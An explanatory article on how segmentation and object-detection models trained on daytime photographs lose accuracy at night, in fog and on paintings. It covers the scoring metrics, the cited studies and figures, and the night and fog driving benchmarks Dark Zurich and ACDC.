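# Testing Driving and Object-Detection Models on Night Scenes, Fog and Paintings

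## What these models do and how a change of domain is tested

Computer vision models label what an image shows, such as which part is road, where the pedestrians are, or whether an animal is a cat or a dog. They learn from images that people have labelled by hand, and they work best on images of the same kind. A model trained on daytime streets usually makes more mistakes on the same streets at night or in fog, and a model trained on photographs makes more mistakes on paintings. Researchers call such a difference between training and test images a domain shift. To measure its effect on accuracy, they train a model on one collection of images and test it on another. Two standard pairs are Cityscapes with Dark Zurich (street scenes by day and by night) and Pascal VOC with Watercolor2k (photographs and watercolours).

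### Segmentation and detection

A photograph taken from behind a windscreen might show a road, a pavement on the right, one parked car, and two pedestrians, one partly hiding the other. A semantic segmentation model turns this photograph into a map of the same size, with one class for every pixel, such as road, pavement, car, person, building or sky. The two pedestrians appear as a single patch of "person" because the map doesn't distinguish between individuals of the same class.

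An object detection model takes the same photograph and returns a list of objects. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, write each entry as a triple (b, c, s), where b is a bounding box, c is a class and s is a confidence score. The ideal list for this street has three entries, one for the car and one for each of the two persons, and none for the road or sky.

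Labeling images for segmentation by hand is slow. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues estimate in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* that outlining an object can easily take ten times as long as drawing a box around it. For street scenes, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) report in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* that labeling and checking each image took more than an hour and a half on average. Few groups can repeat that work for every kind of weather, so it matters how well an existing model works in conditions it wasn't trained on.

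### Scoring a segmentation

The usual score is intersection over union, or IoU. Suppose a tiny image has 100 pixels and the car covers 40 of them. The model labels 50 pixels as car, and 30 of those really are car. That makes 30 true positives (TP), 20 false positives (FP) and 10 false negatives (FN), the car pixels that the model missed. Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 30 / (30 + 20 + 10) = 0.5.

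Precision is the share of the model's "car" pixels that are right, here 30/50 = 0.6. Recall is the share of the real car pixels that the model found, here 30/40 = 0.75. Most papers multiply all these scores by 100.

An earlier measure counted only the share of a class's true pixels that the model labelled correctly. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues explain in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that they gave it up because a model that labels the whole image "car" gets a perfect score for cars. In the example above, that model would have an IoU of 40/100 = 0.4.

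The mIoU is the mean of the IoU over all classes. Cityscapes calculates each class's IoU from pixel counts added up over the whole test set, leaving out "void" pixels, which annotators marked as unclear or irrelevant. Big objects therefore dominate the score for their class, and a bus beside the camera outweighs a dozen distant ones. Cordts and colleagues showed this by shrinking the human labels by a factor of eight, enlarging them again and scoring the result as if a model had produced it. The mIoU was still 90.7, while a variant that covers only people and vehicles, and weights large and small ones equally, gave 82.8. They also found that ignoring the image and always predicting the most common class at each pixel position gives an mIoU of about 10.

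### Scoring a detector

For boxes, IoU is the area the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. Under the Pascal VOC rules, a prediction counts as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5. This is fairly lenient, since a predicted box of the right size passes if it is shifted sideways by less than a third of its width. Everingham and colleagues set the threshold "deliberately low" because boxes drawn by people are also inexact, for instance around a person with arms and legs spread. A second box on an object that already has one counts as a false detection.

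The confidence scores now come in. Sort all boxes for one class, across all test images, from most to least confident, and go down the list. Say the test images contain four cars and the detector returns five "car" boxes:

| Rank | Outcome | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | correct | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | false, a skip at the kerb | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
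| 4 | correct | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | false, second box on one car | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In this example with four cars, precision is 1.00 over the first half of the recall axis, 0.75 over the next quarter, and 0 over the last quarter because the detector never found the fourth car. So AP = 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875, or 68.8%.

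The Pascal VOC competition at first used a coarser rule, which averages precision at eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, ..., 1), taking at each level the best precision reached at that recall or higher. Under this rule, the same five boxes score (6 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.75) / 11, or 68.2%. Everingham and colleagues write that the competition changed the rule in 2010 because it was too crude to separate weak methods.

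AP50 is AP with the overlap threshold set at 0.5. Plain "AP" can mean a stricter measure. Cityscapes, for example, has a separate task of outlining individual road users, for which it averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. One early baseline on that task scored 4.6 on the average and 12.9 at 0.5 alone.

The mAP is the mean of AP over all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The Pascal VOC 2007 test set has 4,528 persons and 206 dining tables, but each class has a weight of one twentieth in the mAP. AP uses confidence scores only to rank the boxes. If fog halved every score, AP would not change, but a car that brakes only for boxes above a fixed confidence would ignore some of the boxes it used to brake for.

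### Source, target and shift

A model learns from labelled images in the source domain and is tested on a different kind of image, the target domain. The usual definitions of the difference between the two come from *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012). For an image x with labels y, a shift exists whenever the joint distribution P(x, y) differs between training and test. In the simplest case, covariate shift, the distribution of images P(x) changes while P(y | x), the distribution of labels for a given image, stays the same. Deshmukh and colleagues classify changes in illumination, fog and image style as covariate shift, because the pixels look different but a pedestrian is still labelled "person".

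In real pairs of datasets, class frequencies tend to differ as well. Pascal VOC and Watercolor2k share six classes. Cars make up 16% of the labelled objects in those classes in VOC's 2007 training and validation photographs, but 3% in the watercolours that Inoue, Furuta and colleagues (2018) collected for *Cross-Domain Weakly-Supervised Object Detection through Progressive Domain Adaptation*. Scene layout can differ too. Cityscapes shows busy inner cities and averages 7.0 people per image, while KITTI, an older driving dataset from Karlsruhe with more suburban traffic, averages 0.8. Any of these differences can reduce a model's accuracy, and a single mIoU or mAP score does not show which of them did.

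The assumption that labels keep their meaning can fail when different teams write them, because one team may label as "grass" what another labels as "lawn". Moreno-Torres and colleagues call a change in the relation between inputs and classes concept shift, and they considered the problem impossible to solve when the inputs also change. A target dataset that reuses the source's class definitions avoids most of this problem.

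### The two usual sources

Cityscapes is the default source dataset for driving. Cordts and colleagues recorded it from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly German, in spring, summer and autumn, and avoided heavy rain and snow. Annotators labelled 5,000 frames in fine detail: 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The organisers withhold the test labels. The frames are split by city, so no city appears in both the training and test sets. The annotators used 30 classes, but the benchmark scores only 19 and excludes the rest as too rare.

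It succeeded partly because of its size. The earlier CamVid dataset has only ten minutes of video from Cambridge, with about 700 labelled frames. The class list probably mattered as much, since a test across datasets needs classes that the datasets share. *Exploring Probabilistic Modeling Beyond Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), for example, trains on one of five driving datasets that share 19 classes and tests on the other four.

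Cityscapes can also be the target instead of the source. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews more than 40 methods that mostly train on computer-generated street scenes and are tested on Cityscapes as one of the unseen targets.

Even this fairly uniform collection contains a small domain shift. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on the 500 validation images and scored it on parts of the test set. It scored 4.5 points higher on cold days, which were mostly cloudy, than on the whole test set, and 0.9 points lower on warm, sunny days. They attribute this to the softer light under cloud. Training for one condition raised the score on that condition but not on the balanced test set.

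Pascal VOC, the dataset of a yearly competition that ran from 2005 to 2012, is the default source of photographs. Its 20 classes are person, seven kinds of vehicle, six animals and six household objects. Experimenters commonly pool the training and validation images from 2007 (5,011) and 2012 (11,540), for a total of 16,551.

Everingham and colleagues took the 2007 images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the photographers had not taken them with object recognition in mind. Annotators then marked every object of the 20 classes in each image. Precision depends on this complete labelling, because if volunteers label only what they like, nobody can tell a false alarm from an object they skipped. The organisers also published scoring software with the data, and by the time of that paper researchers had accepted Pascal VOC as the benchmark for detection. It also suits work on paintings, because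 its classes include subjects that artists paint, such as people, dogs and birds. Inoue and colleagues picked their six classes from those that Pascal VOC shares with a large online art collection.

### Train on one, test on the other

In the basic test, researchers train a model on labelled source images and then freeze it, so that its parameters no longer change. They run it on target images that people have labelled, compute the mIoU or mAP, and compare the scores.

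Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, ran an early version of this test with six collections of ordinary pictures, including Pascal VOC. They trained a classifier on each collection to find images containing a car, then tested it on all six. AP averaged 53.4 when the training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones. The collections differed in habits such as which side of a car photographers preferred, even though nobody had deliberately changed the weather or the medium. A program for identifying which of twelve datasets an image came from was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

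A change of dataset does not always reduce performance that much. Cordts and colleagues took a network trained on Cityscapes and applied it, without further training, to CamVid and to two labelled subsets of KITTI. Average recall on CamVid was 72.6, compared with a previous best of 62.9 from a method built for that dataset. On the two KITTI subsets it was 70.9 and 81.2, compared with 61.6 and 82.2. These are all ordinary street scenes, and better training data, together with a different network, seems to have outweighed any loss from the change of city.

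What to compare with is less obvious than it looks. The natural choice is the same model's score on source images. But the person detector that Torralba and Efros trained on Pascal VOC scored 56.3 on its own collection and 59.8 on average on the other five. The shift hardly helped it; some of the other collections just contain easier pictures. A fall from source score to target score can mislead in the same way, since part of it may only mean that the target images are harder for any model. It is safer to hold the target images fixed and change how the model was prepared. There are four common ways to prepare one:

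- A source-only model trains on labelled source images and goes to the test as it is.
- Unsupervised domain adaptation adds unlabelled target images to the training.
- Domain generalisation uses no target images and aims at several unseen domains at once.
- An oracle trains with target labels and serves as a reference for what is attainable.

Inoue and colleagues split the 2,000 paintings in Watercolor2k in half. Their source-only detector, trained on the 16,551 photographs, reached an mAP of 49.6 on the test half. Their oracle, the same detector trained further on the labelled boxes of the other half, reached 58.4.

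## How night, fog and painting make a model fail

A model trained on clear daytime photographs can fail on a new image because the image lacks the information the model needs, as when a dark coat blends into a dark wall. It can also fail because the information is present in a form that the training images never showed. Better training helps only in the second case, so it matters how much of a drop in performance comes from the image and how much from the model.

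### Night

A camera sensor counts the photons that reach each pixel while the shutter is open. The count varies at random even when the scene stays still. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the count typically differs from that average by √N. A sunlit wall that sends 10,000 photons to a pixel gives a reading accurate to about 1%. At night the same wall might send 100, so the reading is off by about 10% and a smooth wall looks grainy.

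In low light, a camera can use a longer exposure to collect more photons, but a car at 50 km/h moves 46 cm in a thirtieth of a second, so nearby objects blur. It can also brighten the image by amplifying the signal, but this amplifies the noise too. If the camera does neither, it records the darkest parts of the scene in only a few nearly black levels. The pattern of light also changes at night. By day, the sky is the brightest part of a street scene and lights the road fairly evenly. At night, the sky is dark, the headlights light a patch of road, and lamps and windows are the brightest things in view.

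Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020), in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, measured the damage class by class. They took two segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes by day, RefineNet and DeepLab-v2, and ran them on the 151 night images of the Dark Zurich test set. The IoU scores were:

| Class | RefineNet | DeepLab-v2 |
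|---|---|---|
| Road | 68.8 | 79.0 |
| Car | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| Rider | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Building | 46.8 | 53.0 |
| Vegetation | 43.1 | 43.5 |
| Person | 36.9 | 37.4 |
| Motorcycle | 33.6 | 30.4 |
| Traffic light | 30.4 | 20.2 |
| Pole | 29.8 | 22.5 |
| Traffic sign | 26.9 | 22.1 |
| Train | 24.0 | 52.3 |
| Sidewalk | 23.2 | 21.8 |
| Wall | 20.8 | 13.3 |
| Terrain | 14.3 | 10.4 |
| Fence | 12.6 | 11.2 |
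| Bicycle | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| Truck | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Sky | 0.3 | 18.0 |
| Bus | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| **mIoU** | **28.5** | **28.8** |

RefineNet labelled almost none of the sky as sky. It most likely labelled it as building, though IoU doesn't show which wrong label a model used. In daytime street scenes the sky is bright and smooth, and a large dark area in the upper half of the image is usually a building or a tree. At night the sky is also a large dark area, and the roof edges that would separate it from the buildings fade into it. Human annotators make this mistake too. Sakaridis and colleagues inspected 345 labelled night images from BDD100K, another driving dataset, and found severe labelling errors in about 70% of them, often sky labelled as building. When a model labels a sky pixel as building, the IoU for both classes falls, because the pixel is a false negative for sky and a false positive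 for building.

The road scores best at night. It fills the bottom of nearly every driving image, and the car's headlights shine on it. The sidewalk's IoU is only 23.2. It differs from the road by a kerb and a slight change of surface, which are hard to see in the dark. Cars, which have lights, score far better than pedestrians.

The lowest scores in the table are uncertain, because the test set has only 151 images and the score for a rare vehicle may depend on a handful of examples. Sakaridis and colleagues also tested six models adapted to night, and all six scored 0.0 on buses, including one that raised the truck score from 6.8 to 66.0. The two day-trained networks differ by 28 points on trains and 18 on sky, although they have the same type of backbone (the pretrained part of a network that turns an image into features) and nearly equal mIoU. RefineNet's mIoU was low beyond the Zurich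 set too, at 31.5 and 26.6 on two other sets of night images.

Some of this loss is unavoidable for any model that sees only the night image. Annotators could not identify about a quarter of Dark Zurich's labeled pixels from the night image alone and needed a daytime photograph of the same place to label them. The scores in the table include those pixels.

Darkness is only part of the problem, since brightening the images lowers the model's scores further. Sakaridis and colleagues processed the night images before giving them to the day-trained RefineNet. A standard contrast-stretching method lowered the mIoU from 28.5 to 23.0, and two networks built to enhance dark photographs lowered it to 22.4 and 17.9. A network that translates night images into daytime ones lowered it to 7.2. The processed images often look clearer to a person but still don't look like Cityscapes images, and the researchers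 blame this mismatch for the result. Earlier work on fog also found that removing haze before segmentation did not help.

### Fog

Fog is simpler than night, and a short formula describes most of what it does. Water droplets scatter part of an object's light out of the line of sight, and they scatter light from the surroundings into it. For each pixel, the usual model is

I = J·t + L·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

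Here I is the brightness the camera records, J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, and L is the brightness of the fog. The distance to the object is d, and β measures how dense the fog is. The share of the object's light that reaches the camera is t.

In dense fog with β = 0.02 per metre, a pedestrian 50 m away has βd = 1, so t = exp(−1), or about 0.37. In this example, the pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 50 in clear air, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the wall just behind it has 150. The fog has a brightness of 200. In the fog the coat becomes 50 × 0.37 + 200 × 0.63, about 145, and the wall becomes about 182. The difference between them shrinks from 100 to 37, because the fog adds the same amount of light to both surfaces and lets through only 37% of the original contrast.

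Because t falls exponentially with distance, the same fog leaves 82% of the contrast at 10 m, 14% at 100 m and 5% at 150 m. Distant objects, which already cover few pixels, fade first.

Researchers have applied this formula to Cityscapes by computer, which gives the same street with and without fog. Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026), in *LiDSeg*, list the mIoU of standard segmentation networks on these images. Five of them are:

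| Network | Clear | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1 | 60.9 | 58.8 | 54.2 |
| STDC1-Seg | 71.8 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 56.1 |
| DDRNet-23s | 77.8 | 66.1 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| SegFormer | 81.0 | 70.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| Mask2Former | 83.5 | 76.2 | 74.5 | 70.8 |

Much of the accuracy loss occurs in the lightest fog. At β = 0.005, 78% of the contrast at 50 m remains and a person would have little trouble with the scene, but SegFormer loses 10.5 points, more than half of its total loss of 18.7. Accuracy in clear weather is also a poor guide to accuracy in fog. DDRNet-23s leads STDC1-Seg by six points without fog but ties with it in dense fog.

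So most of the loss probably doesn't come from missing information. Leta and colleagues give more direct evidence. They added a small branch to BiSeNetV2 and trained it on pairs of clear and foggy images, with the extra task of reconstructing the clear image from the foggy one. The mIoU in dense fog rose from 54.2 to 74.2 on the same test images, and the average shift in the network's internal features when fog covers a scene fell from 0.343 to 0.186. Foggy training images were not enough by themselves. A widened BiSeNetV2 trained on the same foggy images without the branch reached only 56.9.

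Night is harder to correct for than fog. Leta and colleagues compared how bad conditions change the red, green and blue channels of an image. In fog, rain and snow the three channels change together, with a correlation above 0.8, so a network can undo much of the damage by rescaling whole channels of its features. At night the correlation is about 0.5, because the noise depends on the brightness of each pixel and artificial light falls unevenly. Even a RefineNet trained on labelled images does worse at night. On ACDC, a dataset of real driving scenes in bad conditions, it scores 55.5 at night, compared with 65.7 in fog, 68.7 in rain and 65.9 in snow.

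### Painting

Night and fog change the light that reaches the camera, while a painter redraws the object itself. A painted cat may have flat blue fur, a thick black outline or none, and a head half the size of its body. No formula links the painting to a photograph of the same scene. Some of the layout remains, with the legs still below the body and a cyclist still on top of the bicycle.

Inoue and colleagues examined the resulting errors on Clipart1k, their collection of 1,000 clip-art images with all 20 Pascal VOC classes. They used SSD300, a detector that predicts all its boxes in a single pass, trained only on photographs. On that collection its mAP was 26.8, compared with 55.4 for the same detector trained further on labelled clip art. For animals and vehicles, they sorted the boxes that the detector returned into five groups:

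- Correct: the right class, with an IoU above 0.5.
- Poor location: the right class, with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5.
- Similar class: an IoU above 0.1 with an object of another class in the same family, such as a dog labelled "cat".
- Other class: an IoU above 0.1 with an object from a different family, such as a dog labelled "car".
- Background: an IoU below 0.1 with every object.

The detector mostly confused objects with other classes or with the background, and misplaced boxes were a smaller problem. It often put a reasonable box around a drawn animal but gave it the wrong name. The method sorts only the boxes the detector produced, so an animal that received no box appears in none of the five groups.

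Inoue and colleagues tested the same detector on watercolours, clip art and comics. Among the six classes that all three collections share, the bicycle had the highest AP every time (79.8, 49.5 and 43.9), while the cat had 35.1, 2.5 and 12.9. A bicycle is almost all outline, while a photographed cat is largely fur, so the gap hints that the detector fails partly because art changes an object's texture. However, the watercolours contain only 27 bicycles, and artists probably change a cat's shape more than a bicycle's.

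Inoue and colleagues believe that the domains differ mainly in colour and texture. To imitate that difference, they converted the training photographs into clip-art style with a program that keeps most of the edges. Further training on the converted images raised the mAP on Clipart1k from 26.8 to 38.0, so colour and texture seem to explain a good part of the loss on clip art. The same procedure for watercolours raised the mAP on watercolour images only from 49.6 to 50.4. This is weak evidence that colour and texture explain the loss there too, though the conversion itself may have been poor.

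### Texture or shape

A broader theory is that networks trained on photographs recognise objects by texture, which would explain why paintings confuse them. The main evidence comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small learned filters. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs also used to pretrain many backbones.

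The researchers made images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface of another, to combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures. This produced 1,280 images in 16 categories. The researchers used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The project had 97 participants across nine experiments.

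The score counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of those answers. The widely used network ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%, and the other three networks in between 17.2% and 42.9%.

In another test, closer to the case of paintings, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures of ImageNet photographs with the styles of randomly chosen paintings. ResNet-50's five best guesses included the right class for 92.9% of the ordinary photographs, but only 16.4% of the stylised ones. Training on stylised images raised the second figure to 79.0%, so those images still contained enough information to recognise most objects.

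A network may neglect shape because it doesn't need it. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that added up evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, without using how the patches fit together. It still reached 70.0% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Training rewards correct answers regardless of how the network reaches them, and small patches are enough for many of them.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in the mixed images also carried colours and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the object, which gave a network more texture to detect. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

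Their own test removes one kind of information at a time and measures how much accuracy is left. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories and 20 human participants. To disrupt the overall shape they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, they used a 6 × 6 grid. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduced texture, and conversion to grey removed colour. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what each viewer achieved on the original images:

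| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP ViT, trained on images with text | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

A basic ResNet-50 relies far more on local shape than on texture, and newer networks rely less on either. Burgert and colleagues suggest that reliance on local shape may also have produced the earlier result, because the textures unintentionally included pieces of outline.

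Burgert and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their test. Smoothing reduces texture without removing it, and by their measure about half remained after a similar filter. Shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also criticises the mixed-image test, but argues that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for fine texture either, so the question is still open.

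The two accounts differ less on paintings than their titles suggest, because brushwork both replaces the texture of fur and redraws the small contours of an ear or a paw. A network that relies on either will do badly. Both experiments tested the classification of altered photographs, not the detection of objects in real paintings. The difference between the accounts matters in practice when choosing a model. If Burgert and colleagues are right, a backbone with modern training should already lose less accuracy on paintings than the ones tested in 2018.

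### How an error passes through a detector

A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN locates possible objects before it classifies them. Its backbone first computes features for the whole image. A proposal network then scores many candidate regions by how likely each is to contain an object of any kind, and keeps the highest-scoring ones as proposals. A classifier assigns each proposal a class or rejects it as background, and box regression adjusts the edges of the proposal's box.

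Deshmukh and colleagues trace how a domain shift passes from one stage to the next. For the pedestrian at 50 m in dense fog, 37% of the contrast is left, so the features around the coat look more like those of the wall. The proposal network gives the region a lower score, and it may drop off the list. If it stays, the classifier must tell a person from a post using the weakened features. Box regression can go wrong even when the class is right, because it learned to convert features of a certain strength into distances, and fog changes that strength.

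Losing the proposal is the one error that no later stage can repair, since the classifier and the box regression only work on regions that they receive. Deshmukh and colleagues express this as

P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | b, x) P(b | x) db,

where x is the image, b the proposals and y the final detections. If P(b | x) is close to zero for every set of proposals that covers the pedestrian, a better P(y | b, x) hardly changes the result.

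Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians, and the proposals cover 95 of them by day but only 70 at night. Even with a perfect classifier and perfect box regression, night recall would be 70% and AP could not exceed 70%. A classifier that recognises 80% of the pedestrians it receives would find 56 at night. Improving it to 90% would raise that to 63, but it still could not find the 30 pedestrians that the proposals miss.

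One-stage detectors such as SSD300 start from anchors, a fixed grid of candidate boxes that covers the whole image, instead of a separate list of proposals. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that anchors play the same role as proposals, because their sizes and shapes suit the source images. The comparison is loose, since a fixed grid never drops a region and an object disappears only when its score is too low. The design made little difference on Clipart1k. Inoue and colleagues measured an mAP of 26.2 for Faster R-CNN, 26.8 for SSD300 and 25.5 for YOLOv2, another one-stage detector, when all three were trained only on photographs.

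Missed objects seem to be a large part of the problem in bad driving conditions. *RT-SDGOD* (2026), a study of fast detectors at night and in fog and rain, describes the loss of accuracy as "omission-dominated". Its improved detector missed fewer objects in all five kinds of scene tested. It gained most on rainy nights, with 10.1 points of AP for motorcycles and 9.1 for buses, compared with 3.3 for buses on clear nights. *PACF* (2025) uses a tool that calculates how much AP50 would rise if all errors of a single type were corrected, such as wrong classes, poorly placed boxes or missed objects. By this measure, missed objects were a much smaller problem for an adapted detector than for the source-only one.

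These results are compatible with the analysis of Clipart1k, where confusion between classes was the main error, because that analysis left out objects without a box. Determining whether drawings cause fewer misses than night scenes would require counting misses the same way on both.

Deshmukh and colleagues recommend three extra measurements for finding the weak stage. The first is proposal recall, the share of true objects that at least one proposal covers. The second is classification accuracy on the true boxes, which shows how well the classifier would do if the proposals were perfect. The third is the average location error of the correct detections, which measures the box regression separately. In the example with 100 pedestrians, proposal recall would fall from 95% to 70%, so the tester would know to work on the proposals before changing the classifier.

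## Choosing a night or fog benchmark for driving

Darkness and fog also confuse the people who label test images. If an annotator mistakes a patch of black sky for a building, a model that correctly labels it as sky loses points. Anyone choosing a benchmark should first check how its makers labelled the parts of an image that are hard to see. They should also check the number of test images, because careful labelling takes hours per image and most night and fog sets are small. Some popular benchmarks contain no real night or fog, only clear photographs altered by software to look dark or foggy.

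### Night in one city

Dark Zurich is the usual night target dataset for models trained on Cityscapes. *MULTIAQUA* (Muhovič and Perš, 2025) lists it and the older Nighttime Driving as the two datasets researchers commonly use for night driving.

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2019) recorded the Dark Zurich dataset for *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*. They drove several laps in separate parts of Zurich, repeating each lap on the same day from daylight through twilight into night. They filmed with one GoPro Hero 5, a consumer action camera, at the top of the windscreen. They then used GPS readings to pair each dark image with the daytime image taken closest to the same spot.

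One lap supplies the validation images and another the test images. The other laps supply 3,041 daytime, 2,920 twilight and 2,416 night images for training, at one frame per second and without labels. Annotators labelled 201 night images, 50 for validation and 151 for testing, with the 19 Cityscapes classes.

The annotator labels each night image in two steps. She first sees only the night image and marks the regions she can identify beyond doubt. The rest becomes an invalid region, meaning that a person cannot recognise its content from this image alone. She then labels the image with a daytime photograph of the same place beside it, which may show that a black strip along the road is a pavement with a hedge behind it. She gives those pixels their proper labels, but they stay marked as invalid. Whatever she still cannot identify gets no label and does not count in the score. The invalid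 masks also allow a metric that rewards a model for low confidence in regions that people cannot recognise from the night image.

To check the labels, Sakaridis and colleagues had 20 images annotated twice, by different people. The two versions agreed on the class of 93.5% of the labelled pixels, and the invalid masks agreed on 95%. The labels are accurate enough to show the large errors of a day-trained model, but a half-point lead of one strong model over another means little.

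The daytime photograph helps only with things that stay in place, such as buildings, kerbs and trees. It doesn't show a pedestrian who walked past at night. If that pedestrian's dark coat is invisible in the night image, its pixels end up with no label or with the label of the wall behind. Dark Zurich can therefore measure whether a model finds the pedestrians that a careful person would find in the image, but not how many people the camera missed altogether.

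The 151 test images also cover little road, at most about 7.5 km, because the team took one every 50 metres or 20 seconds, whichever came first. Neighbouring images may show some of the same buildings, so the set provides less independent evidence than 151 images from different streets would.

Papers sometimes mix up the parts of the dataset. *PEPR* (Magrini, Becattini and colleagues, 2026) describes the validation split as 2,416 images, but that is the number of unlabelled night training images. The validation and test sets also give quite different scores, so a reader needs to know which one a paper used.

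### Night in other cities

Nighttime Driving, introduced in *Dark Model Adaptation* (Dai and Van Gool, 2018), is a year older than Dark Zurich. It draws on five rides of about two hours each through several Swiss cities and their suburbs, starting by day and ending at night. Dai and Van Gool picked its 50 night images by hand from 35,000 frames, aiming for variety to make up for the small number.

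Dai and Van Gool had annotators mark pixels as void if poor light made them impossible to identify, and excluded those pixels from scoring. They argued that giving such areas a class label would be misleading. The drawback is that a model loses no points for errors in the darkest parts of the image. Dai and Van Gool call their labels fine, while Sakaridis and colleagues class them as coarse.

Published scores on these 50 images also differ. Dai and Van Gool report an mIoU of 35.2 for the public RefineNet model trained on Cityscapes, while Sakaridis and colleagues report 31.5 for what appears to be the same model. This difference is as large as some reported improvements, so researchers presenting a new result need to score the baseline themselves with the same code.

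About 40% of the object-detection images in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, show night scenes, but only 345 of its 10,000 images with pixel labels do. Most of those 345 contain the severe errors mentioned earlier, because the annotators treated them like daytime images. Sakaridis and colleagues kept the 87 without obvious mistakes and named them BDD100K-night.

The 87 BDD100K-night images are useful because they come from different streets and cameras. Sakaridis and colleagues adapted RefineNet to night using the unlabelled images of Dark Zurich and tested it on three sets. Its mIoU rose by 14.0 points on the Dark Zurich test set and 17.9 on Nighttime Driving, but only 8.3 on BDD100K-night. Part of the gain on the two Swiss sets may come from adapting to a GoPro camera and Swiss streets. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the BDD100K-night images that passed the check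 are probably the ones that were easiest to label.

NightCity is the largest of the night sets, with 4,297 labelled images from several cities around the world. Its test split has 1,299 images, and the set is large enough to train on as well. It has no matching daytime photographs, so its annotators had to judge dark regions from the night image alone. A later revision, NightCity-fine, corrects many of the original labels, and scores on the two versions are not comparable.

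### Separating the weather from the camera

When a model trained on Cityscapes does badly on Dark Zurich, the cause may be the night conditions, the different camera or the different streets. A benchmark can separate the effect of night from the other two if it also has labelled images from the same camera and the same streets in good conditions.

*ACDC*, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues, 2021), contains 1,000 images in fog, 1,006 at night, 1,000 in rain and 1,000 in snow. They were selected from footage filmed in Switzerland with a GoPro Hero 5, mostly in towns but also on motorways and in the countryside. Each condition has 400 images for training, 100 for validation (106 at night) and 500 for testing. The training, validation and test sets come from different places, even across conditions, so a street in the rain training images won't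 appear in the night test images. The organisers withhold the test labels.

The labelling follows Dark Zurich's two steps, but in the second step the annotators can also watch the video the image comes from. This helps them label moving objects that a daytime photograph can't show. For example, a cyclist hidden by darkness in one frame may pass under a street lamp a second later. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average, about twice as long as for Cityscapes.

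Each image has a partner that shows the same place on a clear day. In an extended version of the dataset, Sakaridis and colleagues also labelled 1,503 of these clear images, including 500 for testing. They then tested networks trained on Cityscapes on both kinds of image and compared them with oracles trained on labelled ACDC images of the same kind. The table gives the mIoU:

| Network | Test images | Trained on Cityscapes | Oracle | Gap |
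|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab-v2 | Clear day | 51.7 | 62.5 | 10.8 |
| DeepLab-v2 | All four bad conditions | 38.0 | 55.3 | 17.3 |
| SegFormer-based | Clear day | 68.4 | 72.4 | 4.0 |
| SegFormer-based | All four bad conditions | 56.8 | 67.8 | 11.0 |

DeepLab-v2 has a gap of 10.8 points even on clear days, more than half of its gap in bad conditions. The newer network is less affected by the change of camera, and most of its loss comes from the conditions themselves. The clear-day oracles were trained on only half as many images, which probably makes the clear-day gaps look smaller than they are.

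Results on ACDC also suggest that Dark Zurich is more reliable than its small size implies. The day-trained DeepLab-v2 scored 30.1 on ACDC's 500 night test images, close to its 28.8 on Dark Zurich's 151. This agreement is limited evidence, because the same research group made both sets in the same country with the same type of camera.

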